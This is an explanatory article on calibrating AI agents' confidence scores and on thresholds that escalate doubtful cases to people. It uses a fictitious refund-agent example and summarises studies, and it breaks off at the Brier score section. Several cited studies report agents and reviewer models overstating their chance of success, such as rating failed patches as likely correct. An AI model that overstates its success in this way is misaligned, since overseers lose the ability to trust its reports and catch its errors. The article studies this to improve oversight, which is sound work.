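# Post-hoc calibration of model confidence and threshold-based escalation

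## Stated confidence, calibration and the escalation threshold

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training so that they match how often the model is right. In threshold-based escalation, software acts on the model's answer if its score reaches a fixed value and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. Engineers combine the two so that an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can handle the easier part of a workload alone. Both ideas are older than AI agents. Meteorologists were comparing their percentage forecasts of rain with actual rainfall by 1920, and a machine that could reject smudged characters appeared in the engineering literature in 1957.

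### From answer to action

An agent that handles refund requests for a shop might receive a message from a customer whose parcel arrived broken. The agent reads the order and the refund policy, and answers that the shop should refund the full price. It also reports a probability that this answer is right, say 0.95, which is its stated confidence. A separate function, the calibrator, converts 0.95 to a calibrated score of perhaps 0.84, because the agent was right in 84% of past cases where it stated 0.95. Software then compares 0.84 with the escalation threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the shop pays the refund without anyone reviewing the case, but if it is 0.90, the case goes to a member of staff.

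The calibrator's only input is the agent's stated confidence, so it uses no information about the parcel or the policy. Engineers fit it on a calibration set, a collection of past cases in which somebody has established whether the agent's answer was right. The method is called "post-hoc" because it leaves the agent unchanged, so a team can use it even if it rents its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it.

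In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study a similar pipeline with no calibrator, in which the language model itself decides whether to act. They gave eight models prediction tasks drawn from recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to implement it or escalate. From the replies, they worked out the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. A company that lets the model decide therefore gets a threshold it did not choose and probably does not know.

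An explicit threshold outside the model solves that problem but doesn't improve the confidence estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that if confidence exceeds the true chance of being right by a constant amount, the effective threshold is lower by that amount. If confidence is 0.15 too high, for example, a threshold of 0.90 lets through answers with a 75% chance of being right.

A team could do without a calibrator by searching past cases for the cutoff on the raw scores that works best. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Classifier calibration*, accept that this works, but point out that the team has to repeat the search each time the costs of errors or the mix of cases changes. With calibration, the team does the work once and can then calculate any threshold from the costs with a simple rule. The argument for a calibrator is therefore weakest where a single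 cutoff will serve for a long time, and stronger where thresholds change or where people read the scores and act on them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies: of the cases with a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. In symbols, for every score $s$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a single case can neither confirm nor refute it. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with an explanation formerly on the British weather service's website: a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but over many such forecasts it should rain on about 80% of the days. Likewise, one mistaken refund at a score of 0.95 is no evidence against the score, but fifty mistakes in two hundred refunds at that score would be. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) add in *On Calibration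 of Modern Neural Networks* that perfect calibration is impossible in practice. They also note that the probability in the formula cannot be computed exactly from a finite number of cases, because scores can take any value between 0 and 1. The usual practice is therefore to group cases with similar scores.

Stronger definitions of calibration for multiclass classifiers require the whole list of class probabilities to match the frequencies. Silva Filho and colleagues call the weaker version, which covers only the chosen answer, "confidence calibration", and they complain that some authors overlook how much weaker it is. The weaker version is enough for escalation because the threshold rule needs only the chance that the agent's answer is right, and that answer is often free text with no list of alternatives.

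Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A confidence score can be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose an agent gives ten answers, seven of them right, and assigns each a score of 0.7. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers with that score are right. But they don't help decide which answers to escalate. Their AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either keeps all ten or escalates all ten.

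Now suppose the model gives the seven right answers a confidence of 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.95. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the calibration is poor because 95% of the answers at 0.95 should be right and none are. A manager who trusted these numbers and set the escalation threshold at 0.90 would let all three errors through. A threshold of 0.97 would send all three errors to review and none of the right answers.

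A calibrator can correct the second agent's scores by mapping 0.95 to 0 and 0.99 to 1, because in past cases 0.95 went with failure and 0.99 with success. It can't help the first agent, because a function whose only input is the score must return the same output for ten identical scores. Silva Filho and colleagues generalize this point. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. A calibrator can in principle bring the calibration loss to zero, but it can't remove the refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different outcomes. The first agent's Brier score of 0.21 is all refinement loss and the second's, about 0.27, is all calibration loss, so the second agent is the better choice despite its worse Brier score.

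At a given threshold, coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts without escalating, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With the second agent, a threshold of 0.90 gives a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 30%, while 0.97 gives a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of zero. Researchers use the term selective prediction for letting a model answer only when it is likely enough to be right. This lowers selective risk only to the extent that the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The first agent's scores don't, so no threshold gives its accepted answers a lower error rate than all its answers together.

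Real agents can come close to that first case. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three then-frontier models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. A team could use such estimates to send doubtful patches to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

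Kaddour and colleagues applied a post-hoc correction to the GPT-5.2-Codex estimates, which reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of cases) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC of those estimates was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance, and a correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change the AUROC. The corrected estimates therefore reflect how often the agent fails but give a reviewer very little help in finding the failures.

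### A short history

The practice of checking probabilities against outcomes began in weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those probabilities were slightly too low. Most calibration tables and diagrams still use this layout.

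The threshold came from research on character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of print as a problem in statistical decision theory. Worn type and electrical noise could garble a character, so the system could reject one instead of identifying it. The rule that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed value. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Later authors call the choice to reject an input the reject option. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe it as a third decision, in addition to the two classes, that expresses doubt, and give the example of a tumour diagnosis that is better left to an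 expert. They also note that engineers used the option widely, but statisticians had proved rather little about it.

Chow's machine calculated its probabilities from a known description of the signals and the noise, so their reliability was hardly in question. Most later classifiers have no such description. The support vector machine, popular in the 1990s, separates two classes with a boundary and returns a signed distance from it rather than a probability. Platt (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve that converts these distances into probabilities without changing the trained machine. On three data sets, the results were about as good as those of a comparable model trained to produce probabilities from the start. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) replaced the S-shaped curve with isotonic regression, which allows any step function that never falls as the score rises.

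In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, and for a while such networks seemed not to need post-hoc calibration. That changed in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network of an old design with a modern 110-layer one on the same photographs. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The researchers suggest, without claiming to have proved the cause, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling, a single-parameter version of Platt's method, was often the most effective remedy in their tests. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that most models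 were only slightly overconfident on data like their training data, and became more overconfident as the data differed more from it.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and before fine-tuning these probabilities are generally well calibrated. Fine-tuning a model into an assistant considerably worsens their calibration, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) recounts. Several groups therefore asked models to state their confidence in words. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, had already trained GPT-3 to follow an answer with a phrase such as "90% confidence". These stated confidences were well calibrated on a suite of mathematics tasks and remained moderately well calibrated when the tasks changed. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) collected 53 publications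 on the subject up to July 2025.

That early result came from a model trained specially for the purpose. Asking an ordinary assistant for its confidence works less well. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that the stated numbers were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, but a year later Xiong and colleagues found that they were still overconfident. One suspected reason, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is that models imitate how people talk about certainty in the training text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its outputs, can worsen the problem, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves.

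Agents have been studied less. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) still called research on the calibration of tool-using agents notably sparse in January 2026. Later studies agree that agents are overconfident but disagree about discrimination. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting an agent for its confidence. All three overstated the agents' success rates, and the paper concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Together with the near-chance rankings in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, this makes discrimination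 more worrying than overconfidence, because a calibrator cannot fix poor discrimination.

### The refund agent's 1,000 cases

This worked example uses the refund agent and fictitious data. Staff marked 1,000 of the agent's past answers right or wrong. The agent used only five levels of stated confidence, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
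|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 276 | 24 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 252 | 48 | 84% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 144 | 56 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 80 | 36 | 44 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 220 | 78% |

The agent's accuracy is 78%. Its mean stated confidence, weighted by the number of cases at each level, is 90.6%.

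## Getting a confidence score and labelled cases

Before staff could fill in the refund agent's table, someone had to decide which event the agent's 0.95 refers to, how to obtain that number, and what counts as a correct answer. A calibrator can't fix a bad choice on any of these.

### Which event the score predicts

A language model usually picks each word fragment partly at random, so the same customer message can lead to a full refund on one run and a refusal on the next. If the refund agent would handle a certain message correctly in 70 of 100 tries, its chance of getting that message right is 0.7. But once it has written an answer, a perfect score for that answer would be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

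Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, turn this difference into two definitions. Under response calibration, the score should match the correctness of one written answer. Under capability calibration, it should match the model's success rate on the question over many tries. Let $C$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\mu$ be the success rate on the question. The squared errors of a score $s$ then differ by exactly the variance of the outcomes:

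$$(s-\mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(s-C)^2\right] - \mu(1-\mu).$$

For the message above, a score of 0.7 has no capability error, but its expected squared error against a single answer is 0.21.

An escalation rule that looks at a finished answer needs response calibration, because the shop will carry out that specific answer. Capability calibration suits a rule that runs before the agent starts, such as one that sends hard messages straight to a person. The two targets can differ widely. Yang and colleagues took trivia questions that the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong on a single try and found that its success rates over repeated tries ranged from 0 to 1. They also predicted the chance that another small model, Qwen3-8B, would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 tries. Predictions based on knowing for certain whether one answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154,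 compared with 0.013 for a simple predictor trained on success rates.

Agents add a further choice, because they work in steps. The refund agent might look up the order, read the delivery record and find the policy clause before it decides anything. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step is 95% likely to be right, the errors are independent and the task fails if any step is wrong. The chance of success is then

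$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A threshold of 0.90 on the step scores would stop nothing, and about four tasks in ten would fail.

If step errors aren't independent, the task success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the errors always fall in the same runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one error. The step scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a different counterexample, and the step errors in their recorded agent runs were correlated. They also found that pooling scores from early and late steps can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run.

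An agent can take a detour and still finish the job, so it is often unclear whether a given step was right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore labels every step in an episode as right if the task eventually succeeded and wrong if it failed. Against these labels, the stated confidence of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model was close to chance in three simulated environments (AUROC 0.46 to 0.58). Training the model to predict the outcome raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85.

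Those numbers need care, because a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara controlled for these two variables, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. Further tests showed that it mostly predicted, from the first step, which tasks the model would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

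For refunds, the shop acts on the finished decision, so the 0.95 in the worked example refers to the agent's final answer to the whole case.

### Scores from the model itself

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any model, including one behind a vendor's interface, and adds only a few words to the output. The usual problem is that the scores cluster near the top of the range. The refund agent gave 600 of its 1,000 answers a score of 0.95 or 0.99, and it uses only five values, so the shop has few distinct thresholds to choose from. Real cases can be worse. In the programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average before starting work, but completed 22% of the tasks.

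The quality of stated confidence scores depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues asked three open models to estimate their chance of answering each question correctly before they answered it. The estimates from gpt-oss-20b were among the best scores from any method, but those from Qwen3-8B had a larger squared error than random numbers on three of seven data sets. After the researchers corrected Qwen3-8B's estimates with isotonic regression, they had a smaller error than random numbers on all seven.

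A model computes token probabilities as it writes the answer, so they take almost no extra computation, but not every vendor releases them. They work best when the answer is one of a few fixed labels. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) explains how to add up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each label, discard the rest and rescale so that the label probabilities sum to 1. If the next token is "approve" with probability 0.54, "refuse" with 0.06 and something else with 0.40, the score for "approve" is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 0.90.

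These scores depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the labels and the order of the options. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tries to correct this. The label with the highest probability can also differ from the answer the model would have written out. Fine-tuning can make calibration much worse. *JEV versus LLMs* cites OpenAI figures in which the calibration error of GPT-4's answer probabilities on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after fine-tuning.

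Confidence is harder still to score in free text, because the average probability of the words in an answer partly measures how predictable the phrasing was. If an agent has written its reasoning and ended with "so the customer should get the full price", the matching decision will have a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was good.

A team that runs its own model can train a probe, a linear function that predicts success from the model's internal activations. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the probe took less compute than generating one token and was generally the most accurate method for two of the three models. A team that rents a model and sees only its text can't use this method.

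Agreement among sampled answers can serve as a confidence score without special access to the model. If a team runs the same case ten times and seven of the answers agree, the score is 0.7. Generating ten answers costs more than generating one, and the extra expense may not improve calibration. In tests by Tian and colleagues, asking the model to state its confidence as a number sometimes gave half the calibration error of repeated sampling. Sampling also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. An agent that consistently misreads a clause of the refund policy will get a score of 1. When an agent's answers trigger actions, the extra runs need a test environment so that the agent doesn't, for example, issue the same refund ten times.

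### A separate review pass

A team can also call a model a second time to check the finished work. The reviewer needs no special access to the model, but it needs access to the files and records, and the check can cost a good fraction of what the work cost. The study by Kaddour and colleagues shows how much benefit a team can expect from this check.

The reviewing agents could read and search the repository but not run the tests that decided whether a patch was correct. The researchers collected estimates before the work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and after the patch was finished. For finished patches, they also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a probability. The table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

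| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All the averages are far too high. Surprisingly, for all three models, estimates made before any code existed ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, though this could be luck. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, none of the differences is statistically significant.

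Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, with a note that correctly identified the main risk. The reviewer of the finished patch approved of its logic and estimated the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

Claude's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters. It fell in nearly every run, and slightly more in runs that went on to succeed (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). A rule that escalates when confidence falls would therefore have interrupted successful and failing runs alike.

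The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence the most, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by almost the same amount for correct patches (11 points) as for incorrect ones (12 points). A calibrator can make that sort of correction without a second review, and here it did so much more accurately. For the other two models, the prompt may have added some information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for incorrect patches and 5 for correct ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, though neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

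Using other models doesn't reliably help either. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred the GPT patches, by 19 points. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the task would succeed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those, so a rule that accepts unanimous verdicts would usually have been wrong. These results come from programming tasks, and newer models have since replaced the three in the study, so a team should measure its own reviewer before paying for it. Even so, I don't expect a review prompt alone to fix poor discrimination.

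### Features of the whole run

A reviewer judges what the agent did. Another approach is to measure how confidently the agent wrote each step along the way. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, recorded the token probabilities of entire runs and condensed them into 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step or fluctuates within a step. Others give its values at the first and last steps, or the number and length of the steps. A logistic regression turns this list of features $\mathbf{x}$ into a score:

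$$\text{score} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b),$$

where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from runs with known outcomes, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose such a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 of them, it made smaller errors than neural networks and varied much less between repetitions.

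The features improved discrimination as well as calibration. The better of two versions, which drops uninformative features, had an AUROC of 0.71 on graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.61 for the token probabilities of the last step. On factual questions, the AUROCs were 0.75, 0.66 and 0.70, in the same order. The gain was smallest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the AUROCs were 0.64, 0.61 and 0.60.

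The improvements in calibration look larger, but a team could have achieved some of them with less work. On the science questions, the last-step probabilities had a calibration error of 0.42. Temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.14, and the features reduced it to 0.10.

This method needs token probabilities for every step, so Zhang and colleagues could test only models for which these were available. It also needs labelled runs, and its calibration depends on which tasks they come from. When they trained on factual questions and tested on the science questions, the calibration error was 0.30, three times as high as when they trained on the science questions themselves. A version trained on seven data sets together had a calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that was not in its training data. A version trained on GAIA itself had a higher error, 0.14, but ranked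 the runs slightly better (0.69 against 0.65). A shop with 1,000 labelled refunds would probably do best to train on those.

### Decision models

Since September 2026, several companies have offered models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each, without writing any text. The caller sends some text or data, a question and the permitted options. TypeSafe released the first of these models, Jev, in early access on 15 September, and Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API followed within weeks (Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*).

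AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund example from TypeSafe. Jev estimates the probability that the customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. That probability does not measure whether a refund is right. To check that too, a shop could send the model the case and the agent's answer and ask whether the answer follows the policy. This check would cost very little at Jev's published price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

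TypeSafe advertises the probabilities as calibrated and calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". Outsiders can't examine this claim directly, because the company has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. Islam (2026) points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that the launch post also uses the predictions of larger models as reference probabilities. Agreement with those predictions doesn't show that the probabilities are right.

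Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, had Jev sort the 1,232 messages into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. But only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right. For 6.2% of the messages, the correct category had a probability of exactly 0, so using the model's second choice would not have corrected these errors.

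Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, found that Jev's probabilities on Texas police reports of road crashes were not extreme enough, the opposite of Islam's result. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calibrated Jev on English text, aiming for 95% accuracy among the cases it decided alone, then tested it in 51 locales and found that it met the target in 8. The shop in the worked example could get a decent score from Jev for its English messages and a badly misleading one for messages in other languages.

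Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. They found clear savings in time and money, but no sign that the new format is more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. They also report that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so every threshold above 0.99 has the same effect as 1.00. Jev can also give different answers to the same input, and 4 of 510 labels changed in one repeated run. In one study, asking for a separate probability for each option and rescaling gave much better calibration than asking for a single choice. The evidence is very early and covers essentially one version of one product.

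The interfaces also come with a default threshold of 0.50, which Saha has seen people use without checking. Even a perfect ranking is useless at that threshold if all the scores fall on the same side of it. Saha compared six decision models on 100 records from an apartment-leasing agent. People had marked each record as passing or failing, and OpenAI's model separated the two groups best. Three of the six models could reach 80% on both precision (the share of flagged records that really contain a failure) and recall (the share of failures that the model flags) if the user chose the threshold well.

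### Labelling the cases

A programming task comes with tests, but for most other work somebody has to decide whether the agent was right. The label should cover whatever the software will do without review. If the shop automatically pays the amount the agent states, a justified refund of the wrong amount is a wrong answer. If the agent's email to the customer goes out at the same time, the shop has to decide whether a false statement in it also makes the case wrong. Where the policy allows discretion, any permitted outcome should count as right. Writing these rules down before labelling starts helps, because the calibrated score will be the probability that the labellers would mark an answer as right.

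The absence of a complaint is a poor substitute for checking whether a decision was correct. Customers rarely complain about being paid too much, so a shop that relied on complaints would label most of its overpayments as correct.

Labelling mistakes limit how accurate calibration can be. Suppose staff in the refund example had mislabelled 5% of the answers at random. Of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.99, 92% were correct, but only about 88% would be labelled correct. The calibrator would then return 0.88, and with a threshold of 0.90 the shop would escalate all 300 of those cases unnecessarily, since their true accuracy is above the threshold.

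Label errors can change which model looks better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev and GPT-6 judged the same 240 answers from a benchmark of factual errors. Under the benchmark's original labels, Jev was more accurate (87.5% against 86.7%) and better calibrated. After human reviewers replaced 28 of the labels, GPT-6 led on both measures, with 98.3% accuracy against 95.8%. The reviewers belonged to the research team and did not check a random sample of the benchmark, so the corrected figures are not definitive.

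A language model can label far more cases than staff can. Zhang and colleagues used one to mark their agents' answers, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. That is useful for comparing methods, but a labeller that may be wrong in one case out of ten isn't accurate enough on its own if the shop wants to act on scores of 0.95. People should label at least the high-scoring cases, without seeing the agent's stated confidence, which might sway them. A second person should label some of the same cases to show how often two labellers disagree.

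Finally, the sample has to come from all the traffic that the agent will handle. Labels that arrive only for escalated cases leave out the high scores, where the agent acts alone. A sample drawn from complaints contains too many wrong answers. If staff labelled all 24 wrong answers at 0.99 because customers had complained, but only 24 of the 276 right ones, the agent would appear to be right half the time at that score instead of 92% of the time.

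Random sampling avoids both problems. A team may still label more cases at some scores than at others, perhaps to get precise figures near a likely threshold. This doesn't harm the calibrator as long as the team picks cases at random within each score, because the calibrator only estimates the share of right answers at each score. When the team calculates overall accuracy, though, it has to weight each score by how often it occurs among all cases.

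In the worked example, the 1,000 cases are a random sample of all the refund messages the agent received, in every language the shop serves. Staff marked an answer right if both the decision and the amount followed the policy, and they did not see the stated confidence.

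## Measuring how far confidence departs from accuracy

The refund agent's average stated confidence is 90.6%, but only 78% of its answers are right. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the simplest measure of miscalibration. It can understate the problem, because scores that are too low in one range can cancel scores that are too high in another. It also doesn't show whether wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones, which escalation depends on.

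### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, a team groups cases with similar confidence scores and marks a point for each group, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

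The refund agent's five confidence levels give the points (0.60, 0.45), (0.80, 0.60), (0.90, 0.72), (0.95, 0.84) and (0.99, 0.92). All lie below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident at every level. But the points rise from left to right, so higher confidence does go with higher accuracy.

Each point on the diagram needs an error bar. At 0.60, the agent was right in 36 of 80 cases, so the 95% interval for its true accuracy is about 34% to 56%. At 0.99, with 300 cases, the interval is 89% to 95%. A histogram of the scores under the diagram shows how many cases each point represents. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) recommends reading the two together, because tightly clustered scores carry little information even if the diagram looks good. The refund agent comes close to having this problem because its scores cluster near the top of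 the range.

The choice of groups can hide important differences in accuracy. If the shop used ten groups of equal width, the levels 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 would merge into a single point at about (0.95, 0.84). The diagram would no longer show that accuracy falls from 92% to 72% within that group, and a shop would probably set its threshold in that range.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal. Larger groups count for more:

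$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert a_k - c_k \rvert,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in group $k$, $n$ is the total, $a_k$ is the share of right answers and $c_k$ is the average score. For the refund agent, the calculation is as follows.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Gap | Share of cases | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.021 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
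| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| ECE | | | | 0.126 |

The result equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy because the agent is overconfident in every group, so no gaps cancel. When every gap has the same sign, the grouping doesn't affect the ECE. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes an underconfident model. Its average confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy 0.767, every group lay above the diagonal, and the ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 groups. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but the direction matters for escalation. An underconfident model sends too many good answers to people, which costs money, while an overconfident one lets mistakes through.

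The grouping affects ECE when the gaps between confidence and accuracy have different signs. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers a score of 0.82, of which 92 are right, and another 100 a score of 0.88, of which 78 are right. Treated as two groups, the answers have an ECE of 0.10. Treated as one group, they have an average score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero, even though a threshold of 0.85 would escalate the answers that are 92% accurate and accept those that are 78% accurate.

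A very large ECE can show that a confidence score doesn't estimate the probability of success. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, measured an ECE of 0.607 for a controller that picks one of 729 configurations for an agent. The controller's confidence score was the probability it assigned to the configuration it picked, which averaged 0.0014, while the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. Any ordinary threshold on that score would escalate every case. The experiment had only 240 runs with one 7-billion-parameter model, but that is enough to detect a gap this wide.

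### Why small samples overstate the error

In a small sample, even perfectly calibrated scores usually have an ECE above zero. Suppose an agent's answers with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time, and a team checks five of them. The chance that exactly four are right is 41%. Any other result leaves a gap of at least 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. Because the ECE uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and the average ECE over many such samples would be 0.13.

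More cases reduce this bias but don't remove it. If a calibrator mapped the refund agent's five scores exactly to their true accuracies, the true ECE would be zero, but the measured ECE would still average about 0.07 on 100 new cases and 0.02 on 1,000. A team that measures 0.07 on 100 cases can't tell whether its scores are still miscalibrated.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) studied the bias using simulated data with a known true error. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be reliably detected. Subgroups easily fall below these sizes. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an ECE of 36.5 percentage points on a Bosnian subset, compared with 3 to 10 points on the other data, but rightly draws no conclusion from it because the subset has only 15 cases.

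If there are too few groups, errors of opposite sign cancel, but if there are too many, each group has too few cases for a reliable estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with groups containing equal numbers of cases than with the usual groups of equal width. They also proposed increasing the number of groups for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next. For each of ten image classifiers, they used both their measure and the usual ECE to choose among three calibrators. Their measure led to the same choice as their best estimate of the right one for seven classifiers, compared with three for the usual ECE.

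*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids groups. The method fits a calibrator on part of the data and uses it to predict whether each score in the rest is too high or too low. It then averages the differences between outcome and score, counting a difference as positive if it goes in the predicted direction and negative if it doesn't. Chance differences cancel, and the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. Berta and colleagues prove that no estimator can be free of bias, even in the simplest setting, so a team with many distinct scores might report both V-ECE and the usual ECE. For a squared version of the ECE, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives both an estimate and a confidence interval.

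### A useless score with an ECE of zero

Even a perfectly measured ECE does not reflect discrimination. If the refund agent gave every answer a score of 0.78, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but the score could not show which answers to escalate. The agent's real score has a higher ECE but is more useful for escalation, because it separates a group of answers that is 92% correct from one that is 45% correct.

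*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports a real example, a score based on hedging words in an answer. The score was meant to show whether a cheap method of answering from retrieved documents had been good enough. Its ECE was 0.107, a little better than the refund agent's, but its AUROC for identifying cases that needed escalation was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing.

### The Brier score and log loss

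The Brier score doesn't reward the constant score in this way. Its formula is

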